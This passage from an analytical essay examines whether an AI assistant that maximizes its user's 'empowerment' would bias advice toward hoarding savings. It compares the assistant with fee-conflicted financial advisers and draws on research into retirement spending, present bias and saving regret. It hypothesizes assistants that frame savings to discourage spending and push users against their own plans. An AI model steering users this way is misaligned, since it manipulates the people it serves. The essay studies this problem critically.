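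Heitzig and Potham do not discuss a race like Ana and Beth's, but their formula applies to it if each point stands for one bit. With $\xi = 1$, the total is 4 if neither nurse gets the certificate, 1 if both do, and about −0.01 if only one does. An assistant that maximized this total would not start the race, since helping Ana alone would lower it from 4 to −0.01. But if Beth already had the certificate, the assistant would recommend that Ana get it too, since that would raise the total from −0.01 to 1.

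The assistants therefore avoid the race only if they all use the shared objective and expect each other to do so. Customers would also have a reason to prefer an assistant that serves only its own user. If Beth skips the certificate, Ana gets 7 points with an assistant that serves only her and 5 with one that serves both. Users in the bystander experiments similarly did worse when the assistant also served the bystander, so a company that sold the fairer assistant might lose business to one that did not.

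Binding agreements between assistants could help. Heitzig and Potham show that their assistant would commit in advance to certain behavior when this helps a person plan. Assistants that could make such commitments to each other might agree not to pursue the certificate, but Heitzig and Potham do not analyze this case. They also suggest using group power as a limit, so that an assistant could pursue its own user's aims as long as it did not reduce everyone's long-run power. That rule could forbid the first certificate but allow the second, so the race would again depend on whether anyone had started it.

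They acknowledge that they did not study how people affect each other's power, which is what happens in a race. The only experiment in their 2025 paper simulated one person, so it could not test how power adds up across people.

### Options that do not compete

Much of what makes people more capable takes nothing from anyone else. Recovering the use of a hand doesn't weaken anyone else, and getting vaccinated makes the people nearby safer. Someone who learns to read, cook or repair a boat keeps nearly all the benefit when others learn too, and a language becomes more useful as more people speak it. There are exceptions, such as fitness in a race with one medal, but an assistant that focused on health and practical skills would cause little competition.

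Most credentials both teach a skill and give the holder an advantage over other applicants. Suppose the nurses' certificate also teaches them to recognize blood poisoning early, and this skill is worth 4 points to each nurse, whoever gets the post. If both take the course, they have 6 points each, compared with 5 without it, and their patients benefit too. If the skill is worth only 1 point, they have 3 each and would have been better off without the course. The break-even value is 3 points, the cost of the certificate. Economists disagree about how much of graduates' extra pay comes from what they learned and how much from standing out, so it is hard to say whether the skills most degrees teach are worth more than the degrees cost.

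The Korean model has the same complication. The tax that reduced competition between parents also left later generations with fewer skills, so Kim and colleagues could not say that it would make those generations better off.

An assistant that considers only its own user's options cannot tell a course that teaches nothing from one that teaches lifesaving skills, because both may open the same number of jobs. A designer could have the assistant recalculate the course's score assuming that every other applicant takes it too. Other people's assistants cannot cancel out any gain that remains by recommending the same course.

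## What does retirement spending show about advice that favors accumulation?

Saving money seldom sets off a competition like the one for the senior nursing post, but savings only help if somebody eventually spends them. Retirement comes closest to a natural test of whether people do, because retirees who saved for decades have fewer and fewer years left to use the money. Many hardly touch it, even without an AI system discouraging them from spending.

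Economists expected people to save while they earn and spend the savings after they retire, so that their standard of living stays roughly level. Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg proposed this life-cycle model in the 1950s. In its simplest version, people know when they will die and don't want to leave money behind. A woman who retires at 65 with $500,000 and knows she will die at 90 would spend $20,000 a year, ignoring interest. She would have $300,000 left at 75 and nothing at 90.

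### Who spends slowly

In *Why Do Retired Households Draw Down Their Wealth So Slowly?*, French, Jones and McGee (2023) used a national survey to follow Americans from 1996, when they were 71 to 76 years old, until 2014. They sorted households into thirds by lifetime income and measured wealth, including homes, in 2014 dollars. Among single people, the median person in the top third started with about $200,000, and people in this group tended to hold substantial wealth well into their nineties. The middle third spent some of their wealth, and the bottom third had almost none to spend. Couples in the top third started with around $300,000. While both spouses were alive, couples spent their savings at least as slowly as single people did.

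The puzzle of why retirees spend their savings slowly (slow decumulation) is mostly about people with money. Poorer people die sooner, so the survivors in any age group look richer each year even if nobody saves. Comparing people within the same income group reduces this distortion, but French and colleagues conclude that the puzzle remains.

### Reasons to hold on

Retirees do not know how long they will live or what care they will need. French and colleagues cite an estimate that a healthy 70-year-old woman in the top fifth of American incomes can expect to live 16 more years, while an unhealthy man of the same age in the bottom fifth can expect six. Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, pays in full for only the first 20 days in a nursing home. For single people in the middle third, yearly medical costs not covered by Medicare average about $6,000 at age 76 and $26,000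 at age 100. In *Savings After Retirement*, De Nardi, French and Jones (2016) concluded that these risks can explain a significant portion of what American retirees save.

Comparisons between countries partly support the idea that retirees hold on to wealth to cover medical costs. Differences in public health insurance explain about a third of the gap between the rates at which Swedish and American retirees spend down their wealth. But medical costs can't be the whole explanation in Iceland, where retirees also often avoid selling assets although their income drops and the state provides comprehensive health care.

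Some people want to leave money to their families. About 41 percent of American households leave nothing, while the rest leave $335,000 on average. Much of this could be accidental, since people who save for a nursing home but die suddenly also leave money behind. However, when one spouse dies, 31 percent of couples pass money to someone other than the surviving spouse, which is unlikely to be accidental. On the other hand, most studies find little sign that retirees with children spend their savings more slowly than those without.

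Saving for care and saving for bequests are hard to tell apart because the same dollar can serve both purposes. A retiree can keep it for a nursing home and leave it to her children if she never needs one. French and colleagues report that models with and without a bequest motive fit the wealth data about equally well. Researchers have also asked people to divide an imaginary $100,000 between two locked boxes, one that pays only for long-term care and one that goes to their heirs. For many older people, care mattered at least as much as bequests. De Nardi, French and colleagues (2021) modeled both motives in *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?* They found that most households save more for medical expenses than for bequests, but that couples and richer households, who hold most of the wealth, save more for bequests.

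Homes add to the effect because American retirees hold an average of 46 percent of their wealth in housing, and many would rather stay where they are than sell.

People may also want less as they age. A Boston College study described in the trade publication PLANADVISER found that consumption is about 12 to 13 percent lower twenty years into retirement than at the start. Wanting less could explain why people in their eighties spend little, but it makes low spending earlier in retirement harder to explain, because someone who expects to want less at 85 has a reason to spend more at 65. The retirement researcher David Blanchett estimated that a retiree whose spending dips and later recovers could start by withdrawing 6.2 percent of her savings a year, compared with 5.2 percent if she wanted constant spending, according to the same publication.

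Habit seems to play a part too. Morningstar's *Managing Retirement Spending With Better Withdrawal Decisions* found that half of the several hundred wealthy retirees surveyed followed simple rules, such as living off dividends or taking only legally required withdrawals. Many retirees also dislike seeing their balance shrink. In a 2023 survey by an American research institute, only 7 percent of retirees intended to spend down their assets, while 49 percent wanted to maintain them and 27 percent wanted to grow them.

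Keeping money for a nursing home is not accumulation bias, and an assistant would be right to advise it. Wanting a balance to grow at 80, with no use in mind for the money, is closer to the bias and resembles the behavior of the people who earned chocolates they could not eat. An assistant that maximized only its user's empowerment would favor keeping the money in both cases. It would also advise a mother against giving her daughter money for a first home, because the gift would reduce the mother's options and the assistant would not count the daughter's gain.

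### Spending from a pension and spending from savings

Retirees spend income that lasts for life much more freely than they spend savings. Blanchett and Finke (2025), in *Retirees Spend Lifetime Income, Not Savings*, analyzed 7,498 observations of 2,500 American households from 2000 to 2018, all with more than $100,000 in financial assets. The households spent about 80 percent of their lifetime income, such as Social Security and pensions, but only about half of their wages and investment income. Couples aged 65 spent about 2 percent of their savings a year, half the 4 percent that a common rule of thumb allows. Single people of that age spent between 3 and 4 percent.

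*Guaranteed Income*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that an extra dollar of investments was associated with about half as much additional spending as an extra dollar's worth of guaranteed income.

Blanchett and Finke (2024) point out that some of this difference is rational. Suppose a woman has $600,000 and is equally likely to live 10 more years or 30. If she relies on savings and never wants to run out, she can spend $20,000 a year, ignoring interest. An insurer with thousands of such customers expects to pay them for 20 years on average, so before its own costs it could sell her an annuity, a contract that pays her $30,000 a year for life. She would spend 50 percent more with the annuity, even if she didn't mind seeing her savings shrink.

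The households with generous pensions also differ from the rest. Many of them probably had long careers with stable employers, and people who buy annuities may do so because they expect to live long or already intend to spend. Blanchett and Finke compared households of the same age and marital status but did not adjust for health or education. Their results therefore can't show how much a household would change its spending if its savings became a pension.

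They nevertheless estimate that if 65-year-olds exchanged their tax-favored retirement accounts for annuities, couples would spend 115 percent more from that money and single people 9 percent more. They assume that people would spend the new income as readily as other retirees spend their existing pensions. Blanchett works for the investment business of Prudential Financial, an insurer that sells annuities.

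A rule about withdrawals offers better evidence that presentation affects spending. For most of the period, American law required people to start taking money out of tax-favored accounts at 70½, though they were free to save it elsewhere. Among couples, yearly spending from these accounts rose from 2.0 percent at age 65 to 3.8 percent at 80, while spending from other savings rose from 2.1 percent to 3.3 percent. The forced withdrawals may have made savings feel like income. But these figures come from straight lines fitted across all ages, so they cannot show whether spending jumped when the withdrawals began.

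In an older experiment, the share of people who preferred an annuity rose from 21 to 72 percent when researchers changed only the description of retirement savings, from accumulated wealth to income. An assistant that scored its user's options whether or not she used them would have a reason to describe her savings as accumulated wealth, for example by showing her the total every morning.

### A fee on what the client keeps

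Many retirees already have an adviser with a financial reason to prefer that total. Under an asset-based fee, the client pays a yearly percentage of the money the adviser manages. At 1 percent, a client with $1,000,000 pays $10,000 a year. If she spends $200,000 on a boat and a long voyage, the fee drops to $8,000, so the adviser loses $2,000 a year for as long as the money would have stayed in the account.

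The adviser loses the same $2,000 in fees if the client uses the $200,000 to pay off her mortgage, even though that leaves her no poorer. The fee falls by the same amount if she gives the money to charity or buys an annuity. The adviser therefore has an incentive to keep money in the account, which is narrower than an incentive to keep the client rich.

Blanchett and Finke (2023) calculated that a 1 percent advisory fee will take 13.8 percent of a portfolio's present value over the retirement of a couple who start by withdrawing 5 percent a year and earn 6 percent on their investments. If the couple withdrew faster, they would pay less in fees and the adviser would earn less.

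Asset-based fees are the usual way to pay for financial advice in the United States. They make up 72.4 percent of advisers' compensation, according to Cerulli's *More Than 72% of Financial Advisors Are Compensated by Fee-Based Models* (2025). Mercer Advisors acknowledges on its website that its fee can create a bias against paying down debt, making large charitable gifts and buying certain annuities. It says it manages this conflict through its legal duty to clients and a review of every recommendation.

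### What advisers recommend

Evidence that asset-based fees change advice is weaker than the arithmetic suggests, and is most plentiful for annuities. David Lau, whose company promotes annuities to fee-based advisers, told InvestmentNews that the industry used to call recommending annuities "annuicide" because it killed an adviser's practice (*New annuity products don't have 'icky feeling of commission'*).

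The Center for Retirement Research's *Do Financial Professionals Recommend Annuities?* describes a 2023 survey of 400 American professionals. More than 90 percent were at least somewhat concerned that clients would use up their savings, yet about two-thirds had suggested an annuity to fewer than half of their retired clients. Fees could explain this, but the published results do not separate advisers by how they are paid. Some advisers may also have stopped suggesting annuities because clients say no, since only 40 percent of the professionals thought that most clients followed the suggestion. Lau's company found another strong correlation, between how familiar advisers were with annuities and whether they recommended them.

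Commissions create the opposite incentive, to recommend annuities. Egan, Ge and Tang (2021), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied variable annuities, which are often expensive and which insurers pay brokers to sell. Sales were five times more sensitive to brokers' financial interests than to investors'. A broker on commission might therefore tell a retiree that she needs an annuity, while an adviser who charges an asset-based fee might tell her to avoid one.

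The clearest evidence against attributing this advice to advisers' pay comes from Canada. *Financial Advisors and Retirees' Risk-Taking* (Cole, Meeuwis and colleagues, 2025) examines the accounts of more than 37,000 retirees with advisers. These retirees kept 60 to 70 percent of their investments in stocks, about twice what common rules recommend, and stock funds generally pay advisers more. But retired advisers held nearly the same share of stocks in their own accounts, so most of them probably believed in their advice. Years of earning more from stocks may still have helped form those beliefs, and the study doesn't cover how much retirees spend.

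Sincere advice still had a large effect. Clients' age, income, wealth and similar traits explained about 7 percent of the variation in how much they held in stocks. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 36 percent. The pattern was similar among clients who had to change advisers because their old one retired, died or left the business.

Studies that compare how much similar clients spend under different fees are hard to find, and so are studies of paying off debt. In the trade press, Morningstar tells advisers that clients underspend out of fear and coaches advisers to build clients' confidence to spend, which is evidence against the simple view that financial advice encourages hoarding.

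### Giving up a guaranteed income in Britain

British pensions provide a larger test of how advisers' pay affects their advice. In 2015, new rules let people draw on a pension pot as they liked, which gave workers with a guaranteed pension for life a stronger reason to exchange it for a pot of money. The law required them to take advice first if the pension was worth more than £30,000. Many advisers charged only if the client made the exchange, an arrangement called contingent charging. An adviser who charged 2 percent on a £350,000 pension earned £7,000 if the client made the exchange and nothing if the client kept the pension. After an exchange, the adviser could also collect yearly charges for managing the pot.

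*Pension transfer advice* (2020), from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, reports that 69 percent of all advice was to transfer out of a guaranteed pension, although the regulator thought most people should keep theirs. When the FCA reviewed advice from firms that gave a lot of it, it found only about half suitable. Financial Reporter's *New DB transfer data shows 'dramatic impact' of adviser charging structures* gives figures that a consultancy later obtained. When advisers were paid only if the client transferred, 68 percent of clients did so, compared with 28 percent when the fee didn't depend on a transfer.

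That gap probably overstates the effect of the charge, because people who had already decided to transfer may have gone to different advisers from people who were unsure. Tom Ellis's *FCA delays decision on DB transfer contingent charging ban* reports that in 2018 the regulator said its evidence did not show that contingent charging was the main cause of bad outcomes.

The regulator banned the practice in October 2020, with exceptions for people in serious ill health or financial difficulty. Financial Planning Today reported that transfers fell from 32,452 in the year before the ban to 3,981 in 2023–24. Most of the drop came from fewer people getting advice, as their number fell from 58,956 to 9,239. The share of advised people who transferred fell only from about 55 to 43 percent.

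In their official evaluation, *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020*, Bridger, Capuano and Finlayson (2025) could not isolate the ban's effect because rising interest rates had reduced what pension schemes offered for a transfer, insurance for advisers had become more expensive, and the regulator was watching firms more closely. They found some evidence that the ban drove firms out of the market, but its effect on the advice itself was hard to detect.

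### How far an assistant resembles an adviser

An asset-based fee, like a sum of empowerment, grows in every period that the client keeps her money and doesn't include what she enjoys when she spends it. The history of advisers makes it reasonable to worry that such a formula will affect recommendations, and that the effect will be hard to prove even with data on thousands of people. But we can't estimate how large the effect would be for an assistant from that history, or from unspent savings, since retirees without advisers also hold on to their savings, often for good reasons.

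A percentage fee and an empowerment objective also discourage different purchases. An adviser who charges 1% of assets a year loses $2,000 a year when a client spends $200,000, whether on a cruise or on her daughter's medical training. An assistant that maximizes the client's empowerment counts her health, skills and friendships as well as her money, so it might favor a hip operation even though paying for it would reduce an adviser's fees. It could also favor an annuity if the higher income let her do more at 90 than savings would, although she could no longer withdraw the whole sum at once.

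Poorer people have more to fear from the assistant than from the adviser. Suppose a person's options are proportional to her money. Spending a fifth of it then reduces her empowerment by $\log_2 1.25$, or 0.32 bits, whether she started with $1,000,000 or $10,000, so the assistant has the same reason to discourage the spending in both cases. The adviser loses $2,000 in fees in the first case and $20 in the second, and so has little reason to discourage the poorer person.

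Clients can leave an adviser who gets in their way. In the earlier example, talking the client out of her voyage would keep the adviser's fee at $10,000 instead of $8,000, but the adviser would get nothing if she were annoyed enough to leave. Counting only that year's fee, the adviser gains from obstructing her only if the chance of her leaving is below 20 percent. An assistant's objective doesn't include a fee that it could lose. The company behind the assistant would lose a customer if she left, but moving might be difficult if the assistant ran her accounts and calendar.

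American investment advisers also owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests first. Egan and colleagues found that sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52 percent after the US government proposed in 2016 to extend such a duty to brokers who sold retirement products. But these duties may not correct every bias. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Retirement Research, advisers with more income from asset-based fees recommended more stocks, and working for a registered investment adviser, a type of firm that owes this duty, made no significant difference, according to InvestmentNews' *Advisors' equity recommendations often exceed client preferences, study finds*. A company that offered an assistant might owe its users a similar duty, but the duty would change the assistant's advice only if someone changed the assistant's objective.

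The adviser has a selfish motive for telling a client to keep her savings, but she can ask about it, and a firm like Mercer can disclose it. The assistant has no such motive. If she asked whether it gained anything when she kept her savings, it could truthfully answer no and go on advising her to keep them.

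## Would a push toward saving correct people's impatience?

A woman whose assistant keeps telling her to hold on to her savings may be better off if she would otherwise spend them too fast. Börsch-Supan, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues (2018), in *Saving Regret*, asked about 1,590 Americans aged 60 to 79 how they would change their spending and saving if they could redo it from around age 45. Of these, 58.5 percent would have saved more, and only 1.7 percent would have saved less.

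If people err far more often by saving too little than by saving too much, an assistant can do some good without knowing what anyone wants, because encouraging everyone to save will be right more often than wrong. This is the strongest argument for an assistant that favors accumulation. If the argument holds, encouraging saving is not really accumulation bias, because it serves the person.

### Impatience about the present

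The usual explanation for saving too little is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to the present, which leads a person to save less than she planned. The economist David Laibson illustrates it with massages in a lecture, *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2010). Someone may prefer a 15-minute massage now to a 20-minute one in an hour, but if both are moved back a week, she may prefer to wait the extra hour for the longer one.

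An ordinary discount factor cannot produce this reversal, because it treats an hour's wait the same way whenever the hour comes. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed a formula that can in 1968, and Laibson later named it quasi-hyperbolic discounting, according to lecture notes from UC San Diego. It is often called the beta-delta formula:

$$U_0 = u(c_0) + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta^t \, u(c_t)$$

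$c_t$ is what she spends in period $t$, and $u(c_t)$ is the enjoyment it brings. $\delta$ is an ordinary discount factor, like the $\gamma$ in the empowerment formulas. $\beta$ is an additional discount factor on everything later than now, and a value below 1 means present bias.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, $\delta$ is 1 and enjoyment equals minutes of massage. Today, 15 minutes now count as 15 and 20 minutes in an hour count as only 10, so she takes the short massage. When she chooses for next week, both massages are in the future and lose half their value, so she picks the long one, which counts as 10 rather than 7.5. She therefore plans to wait for the long massage but takes the short one when the day arrives.

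### One life in three periods

Suppose a woman has 300 to spend over three periods of her life and earns no interest. Her enjoyment in each period is the natural logarithm of what she spends, so extra money adds more enjoyment when she is spending little. If she doesn't discount future enjoyment, her best plan is to spend 100 in each period.

If she instead has a $\beta$ of 0.5 and doesn't know that she will be impatient later, she gives the first period a weight of 1 and the two later periods 0.5 each. She spends half her money, 150, in the first period and plans to spend 75 in each of the others. But once the second period becomes the present, it has twice the weight of the third, so she spends 100 of the remaining 150 and has 50 left for the third.

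| Plan | First | Second | Third | Lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spending | 100 | 100 | 100 | 13.82 |
| Her own spending | 150 | 100 | 50 | 13.53 |
| An adviser who overcorrects | 50 | 100 | 150 | 13.53 |
| An adviser who hoards | 20 | 20 | 260 | 11.55 |

Her impatience is as bad for her as losing 9 percent of her money, because spending about 91 in every period would also give 13.53. The gap between 13.82 and 13.53 looks tiny because of the logarithm. The hoarding adviser is as bad for her as losing 53 percent of her money.

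Whether the push helps therefore depends on its size. Moving money from the first period to the third improves on her own spending if the amount is less than 100, and the best amount is 50. At exactly 100, she is as well off as she would be without an adviser, but the lean years come at the beginning of her life instead of the end. Above 100, she is worse off than she would be without one.

An adviser might recommend too much saving on purpose, since people seldom follow advice in full. If his client plans to spend 150, 100 and 50 but makes only half of any change he suggests, his advice to spend 50, 100 and 150 leads her to spend 100 each time. But an assistant that runs her accounts would make the whole change, so the same target would make her save too much.

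The adviser at least has a target. An assistant that maximizes a sum of empowerment has no reason to stop at 50, because its score keeps rising while she keeps the money, as with the travel voucher.

### How many people save too little?

The case for the push also depends on how common undersaving is, and estimates differ widely. Scholz, Seshadri and Khitatrakun (2006), in *Are Americans Saving “Optimally” for Retirement?*, calculated how much wealth each of 6,322 American households should have had in 1992, when their main earners were 56 on average. They used up to 41 years of earnings records and allowed for taxes, Social Security, medical bills and an uncertain date of death. They found that 15.6 percent of households had less than their target, and that the median shortfall in this group was $5,260. Many of the other households had far more than they needed.

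That result depends on the researchers' assumptions. When they left out half the value of people's homes, about 39 percent of households fell short. When they assumed that savings earn 7 percent a year instead of 4, which makes saving more worthwhile, 36 percent fell short. They also warned against applying the findings to younger Americans, especially if Social Security becomes less generous. They could not tell whether the widespread surplus was a mistake or money people meant to leave to their children.

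The Center for Retirement Research reached a much gloomier figure in the same year. Its index, described in *What Moves the National Retirement Risk Index?*, put 43 percent of households at risk of a lower standard of living in retirement, even if they worked until 65 and turned all their financial assets into lifelong income. A later brief, *How Would More Saving Affect the National Retirement Risk Index?*, puts the share at 50 percent.

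Part of the disagreement is about how much saving counts as enough. The index measures whether people can keep up their standard of living. In the optimal plans that Scholz and colleagues computed, spending peaks at around 46 and then declines, so a household can meet its savings target and still live more modestly at 75. The index also includes younger households, which are more often at risk.

The later brief estimates that, even on the gloomier view, the share at risk would fall only modestly if workers with a workplace retirement account put in another 5 percent of their pay. Combining extra saving with two more years of work would cut that share to about 25 percent.

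Regret about not saving more has more to do with bad luck than with impatience, so it supports the pessimists less than it seems to. In the survey by Börsch-Supan and colleagues, 73 percent of people who had suffered only bad financial surprises, such as losing a job or becoming too ill to work, wished they had saved more, compared with 36 percent of those who had enjoyed only good ones. Questions about procrastination and similar traits explained just 1.6 percent of the variation in regret. Impatience could matter more than this suggests, because the questions did little to tell people apart: 77 percent said they put things off "some time". *Self-assessed Life-Cycle Saving Behavior in the U.S. and Singapore* (Rohwedder, Hurd and Börsch-Supan, 2026) found that about half of people aged 60 to 74 regretted not saving more, and that in both countries economic shocks mattered far more than procrastination.

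Savings help someone who loses her job whether or not she was impatient, so these results still give an assistant a reason to recommend a reserve. They are a weaker reason to recommend a large one. If one worker in ten will lose $50,000, each worker would need $50,000 in the bank to cover the loss alone, but only about $5,000 to cover it through an insurance fund. An assistant that recommended only saving would have people set aside ten times as much as they need to.

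### What automatic enrollment achieves

The best-studied push toward saving is enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. This has a smaller effect on how much they end up with than economists once believed.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Estimates like those in the early research implied that the policies raised saving by 2.6 percent of income, but a fuller accounting reduced the figure to 0.6 percent. For someone earning $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

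Much of the difference arises because many workers whom the employer does not enroll join anyway within a couple of years, or raise their contributions faster than the workers it does enroll. A graph in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows participation among workers hired before automatic enrollment was introduced rising from about 25 percent in the first month to 80 percent by the twentieth.

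Workers also undo the push. In a larger group of 21 plans, only 43 percent of employees accepted the first automatic increase in their contributions. Some employees leave before they have a right to all of the employer's contributions, and people who leave a job cash out 42 percent of the money in their accounts. The earlier *Potential vs. Realized Savings under Automatic Enrollment* (Beshears, Choi and Laibson, 2018) found that automatic enrollment had added only 4 to 5 percent of first-year pay to workers' retirement balances eight years after they were hired.

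Choi and colleagues point to a model in which present bias explains both the saving and the later spending. Impatient workers do not bother to opt out, so their savings grow, and they spend the money as soon as a change of job gives them access to it.

An assistant could be much more effective than a pension plan at keeping its user saving, because it would stay with her from job to job and could persuade her not to cash out her account. That would help a person who was about to waste the money. But some of the people who opted out or withdrew savings probably needed the cash, and being able to get it protected them.

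Workers can also undo a push toward saving by borrowing. A worker who puts $1,000 into a pension that earns 5 percent, and carries $1,000 more on a credit card that charges 20 percent, is $150 poorer after a year, unless her employer also contributes. Pension records do not show such debts, so a rise in contributions can overstate how much wealth people have gained. Choi and colleagues cite a study of other offsets at many firms. Later withdrawals undid some of the extra saving, but workers' spouses did not cut their own retirement contributions in response.

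### Regret at having enjoyed too little

People can also regret being too careful. Kivetz and Keinan (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, argue that regret over an indulgence fades because the guilt fades, while regret over a missed pleasure tends to last or grow. ("Hyperopia" is the medical term for farsightedness.)

In one of their studies, 69 university students thought about either the winter break that had ended a week before or the one from the previous year. They rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I should have worked more" and "I should have traveled more". Students who thought about the recent break mostly wished they had been more responsible, while those who thought about the older one mostly wished they had enjoyed themselves more. The wish to have had more fun was even stronger among 24 alumni who looked back on their winter breaks forty years later.

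Kivetz and Keinan also asked 63 travelers and park visitors to recall a choice between work and pleasure. People who had chosen work rated their regret at 2.0 out of 7 if the choice was a week old and 3.4 if it was at least five years old. People who had chosen pleasure regretted the older choices less, at 1.4 compared with 2.2. In a follow-up, *Remedying Hyperopia*, they found that shoppers who thought about long-term regret spent more and bought more things for pleasure.

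These are small samples, and alumni at a fortieth reunion are probably more comfortable than most people their age. Direct replications are hard to find. The closest one tests an older finding, that people come to regret what they failed to do more than what they did. According to FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, a 2022 replication supported that pattern in three studies, with weaker effects, but not in a fourth.

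The two kinds of regret are hard to reconcile. Retirees who wished they had saved more, both men and women, often said they would have given up vacations, which the alumni wished they had taken. But the two groups answered different questions. A person who worries about money at 70 thinks of the total she spent, while someone who remembers being 20 thinks of one winter she cannot repeat. Many people may have both regrets, and in that case the remedy is to spend on different things, which a general push toward saving does not achieve.

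### The same push for everyone

This table uses the three-period example to show what happens when an assistant gives everyone the same push. A push of 25 moves 25 from the first period to the third. The person in the bottom row is in her last period and doesn't want to leave money to anyone, so whatever she saves goes unused. The last two columns give the change in lifetime total.

| Person | Spending without a push | Push of 25 | Push of 50 |
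|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 150, 100, 50 | +0.22 | +0.29 |
| Patient | 100, 100, 100 | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Too frugal | 75, 100, 125 | −0.22 | −0.76 |
| In her last period | 100 left | −0.29 | −0.69 |

A gentle push gives the impatient person most of the benefit and does the patient person little harm. If everyone were one or the other, a gentle push of 25 would help on average if more than about 22 percent of people were impatient, while a strong push of 50 would help only if more than half were. The dispute over how many people undersave therefore matters, because the gentle push would do more harm than good if 16 percent do, and clear good if 50 percent do. But the frugal lose as much from a gentle push as the impatient gain, and more than twice as much from a strong one. Retirees, who already tend to spend slowly, are close to the bottom row.

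Some economists would still defend a strong push for everyone. Choi and colleagues cite a model in which people differ widely in present bias and nobody can observe who has it. The best savings system in that model locks away a large part of everyone's wealth until retirement, because extreme impatience does so much damage. But it locks up only about as much as people need to keep their spending steady.

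Saving little is also poor evidence of impatience. In the study by Scholz and colleagues, the median savings target for households in the lowest tenth of lifetime earnings was $2,050. Their targets were low because Social Security replaces a larger share of low wages, these households had raised more children, and some benefits are available only to people with few assets. Poorer households missed their targets more often, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for marriage and other traits. Being single was the only strong predictor of falling short.

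Perfectly patient people may also save nothing if they expect to earn more later. Suppose a nursing student has 40 to live on in the first period and will earn 130 in each of the other two. She would like to spend 100 in each period, but no bank will lend her the difference, so she spends all 40. If her assistant persuades her to save 20, her lifetime total falls by 0.54, nearly twice the loss that impatience caused the woman with 300.

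Many workers face similar pressure. EBRI's *2026 Retirement Confidence Survey Finds Americans Less Confident About Retirement* (2026) reports that 61 percent of workers were confident of having enough money in retirement, down 6 points from the year before. The institute's research director pointed to debt, inflation and the cost of housing and health care. A push to save would not lower workers' rent, and an empowerment objective would push hardest on the people with the least money.

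### Whose judgment counts?

The claim that people save too little by their own standards assumes that each person has a single view of how much to save. The person in the three-period example has a different view in each period. At the start, she prefers spending 150, 75 and 75 to an even split. One period later, she prefers spending 100 and 50 to 75 and 75. In the last period, she would like her earlier selves to have spent almost nothing, because their pleasures are over and she now needs the money.

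A retiree who says she should have saved more speaks from that last position. Börsch-Supan and colleagues tried to correct for this. They reminded half their respondents that saving more means spending less, and the share with regrets fell from 67 to 61 percent. They also let people change their answer if they could not think of anything to cut, but nobody had to give anything up to express regret.

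Many economists judge by the plan she would have made before the first period began, when all three periods were still in the future. $\beta$ then discounts them equally, and she chooses 100, 100 and 100. This standard is reasonable because it does not favor any period for being the present one, but someone still has to choose it because the formula does not determine which standard to use.

Ericson and Laibson point out that people can put the present first without being inconsistent or wanting anyone to restrain them. Suppose a woman has no present bias but an ordinary discount factor of 0.5 per period. She would spend about 171, 86 and 43, which is even faster than the impatient woman, but she would plan this from the start and never change her mind. An assistant that saw only her bank statements might well try to correct her.

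The difference would show in whether she asks for help keeping to a plan. Laibson showed in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) that people with present bias have a motive to limit their own later choices, for example by holding assets that take time to sell. If the impatient woman knew about her weakness, she would give up up to 8 of the 150 she had left after the first period to lock the rest into two equal payments.

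People sometimes commit themselves in advance to pleasure too. Kivetz and Keinan cite experiments in which some people chose a luxury over cash of equal or greater value so they wouldn't spend the money on necessities. The woman who wants a year at sea might pay a nonrefundable deposit on a boat for the same reason.

An assistant that respected her plans would help with both the locked account and the deposit. One that maximized her empowerment in the 2005 sense would count each as a loss of options when she signed. It might still accept the locked account if it predicted that she would otherwise spend the money and have fewer options later. The deposit would bring no such gain unless the voyage opened new options, so the assistant would have little reason to help her pay it.

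## Can the objective be changed so that people also enjoy what they have?

An assistant would help pay the deposit on a boat only if its objective gave some value to the voyage. Researchers have suggested several changes to the empowerment objective, mostly to solve other problems. The changes that would give the voyage value all require information about the person that the original objective doesn't need.

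### A shorter horizon

To offset his proposal's bias toward saving, Cannell suggested tuning the assistant's discount rate to match the person's. The assistant would then give up some distant options for nearer ones. He warned against shortening the horizon too much, because his argument for empowerment depends on a long one.

Suppose the woman who wants a year at sea could also spend her savings on an old car or a three-year course. The car would give her 2 extra bits a month for one year, starting now, while the course would give her 3 extra bits a month permanently, starting in three years. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the course scores 209 bits and the car 23. With a factor of 0.9, the course scores 0.7 and the car 14, so an assistant using the lower factor recommends the car. A month by the sea that doesn't change her options scores 0 with either factor.

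Matching her discount rate therefore helps if she wants to drive this summer more than she wants a better job at forty. It doesn't help with a goal that uses up options, such as taking a trip with the travel voucher, because the sum leaves out enjoyment whatever the discount rate.

Heitzig and Potham's objective has two adjustable discount factors. Lowering $\gamma_r$ makes the assistant give more weight to her power in the near term, and lowering $\gamma_h$ gives more weight to goals she can attain soon. With a yearly $\gamma_h$ of 0.99, a goal she can attain next year counts 1.2 times as much as one that is ten years away, and at 0.9 it counts 6.7 times as much. A lower $\gamma_h$ would therefore favor a voyage she could take next year, but once she had sailed, the voyage would count the same as any other attained goal.

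The assistant would also have to learn her discount rate, which is a fact about her preferences. If she has present bias, the assistant would copy an impatience that she may later regret.

### Adding a reward for enjoyment

Du and colleagues add empowerment to another reward:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}$$

Here $c_{\text{emp}}$ is the weight on empowerment. $R_{\text{original}}$ leaves out the person's own goal, but a designer could add enjoyment to it. Cannell similarly mixes learned values for the short term with empowerment for the long term. The lunar lander game suggests that mixing can work, but in that game the other reward already gave the copilot credit for landing, which the player wanted.

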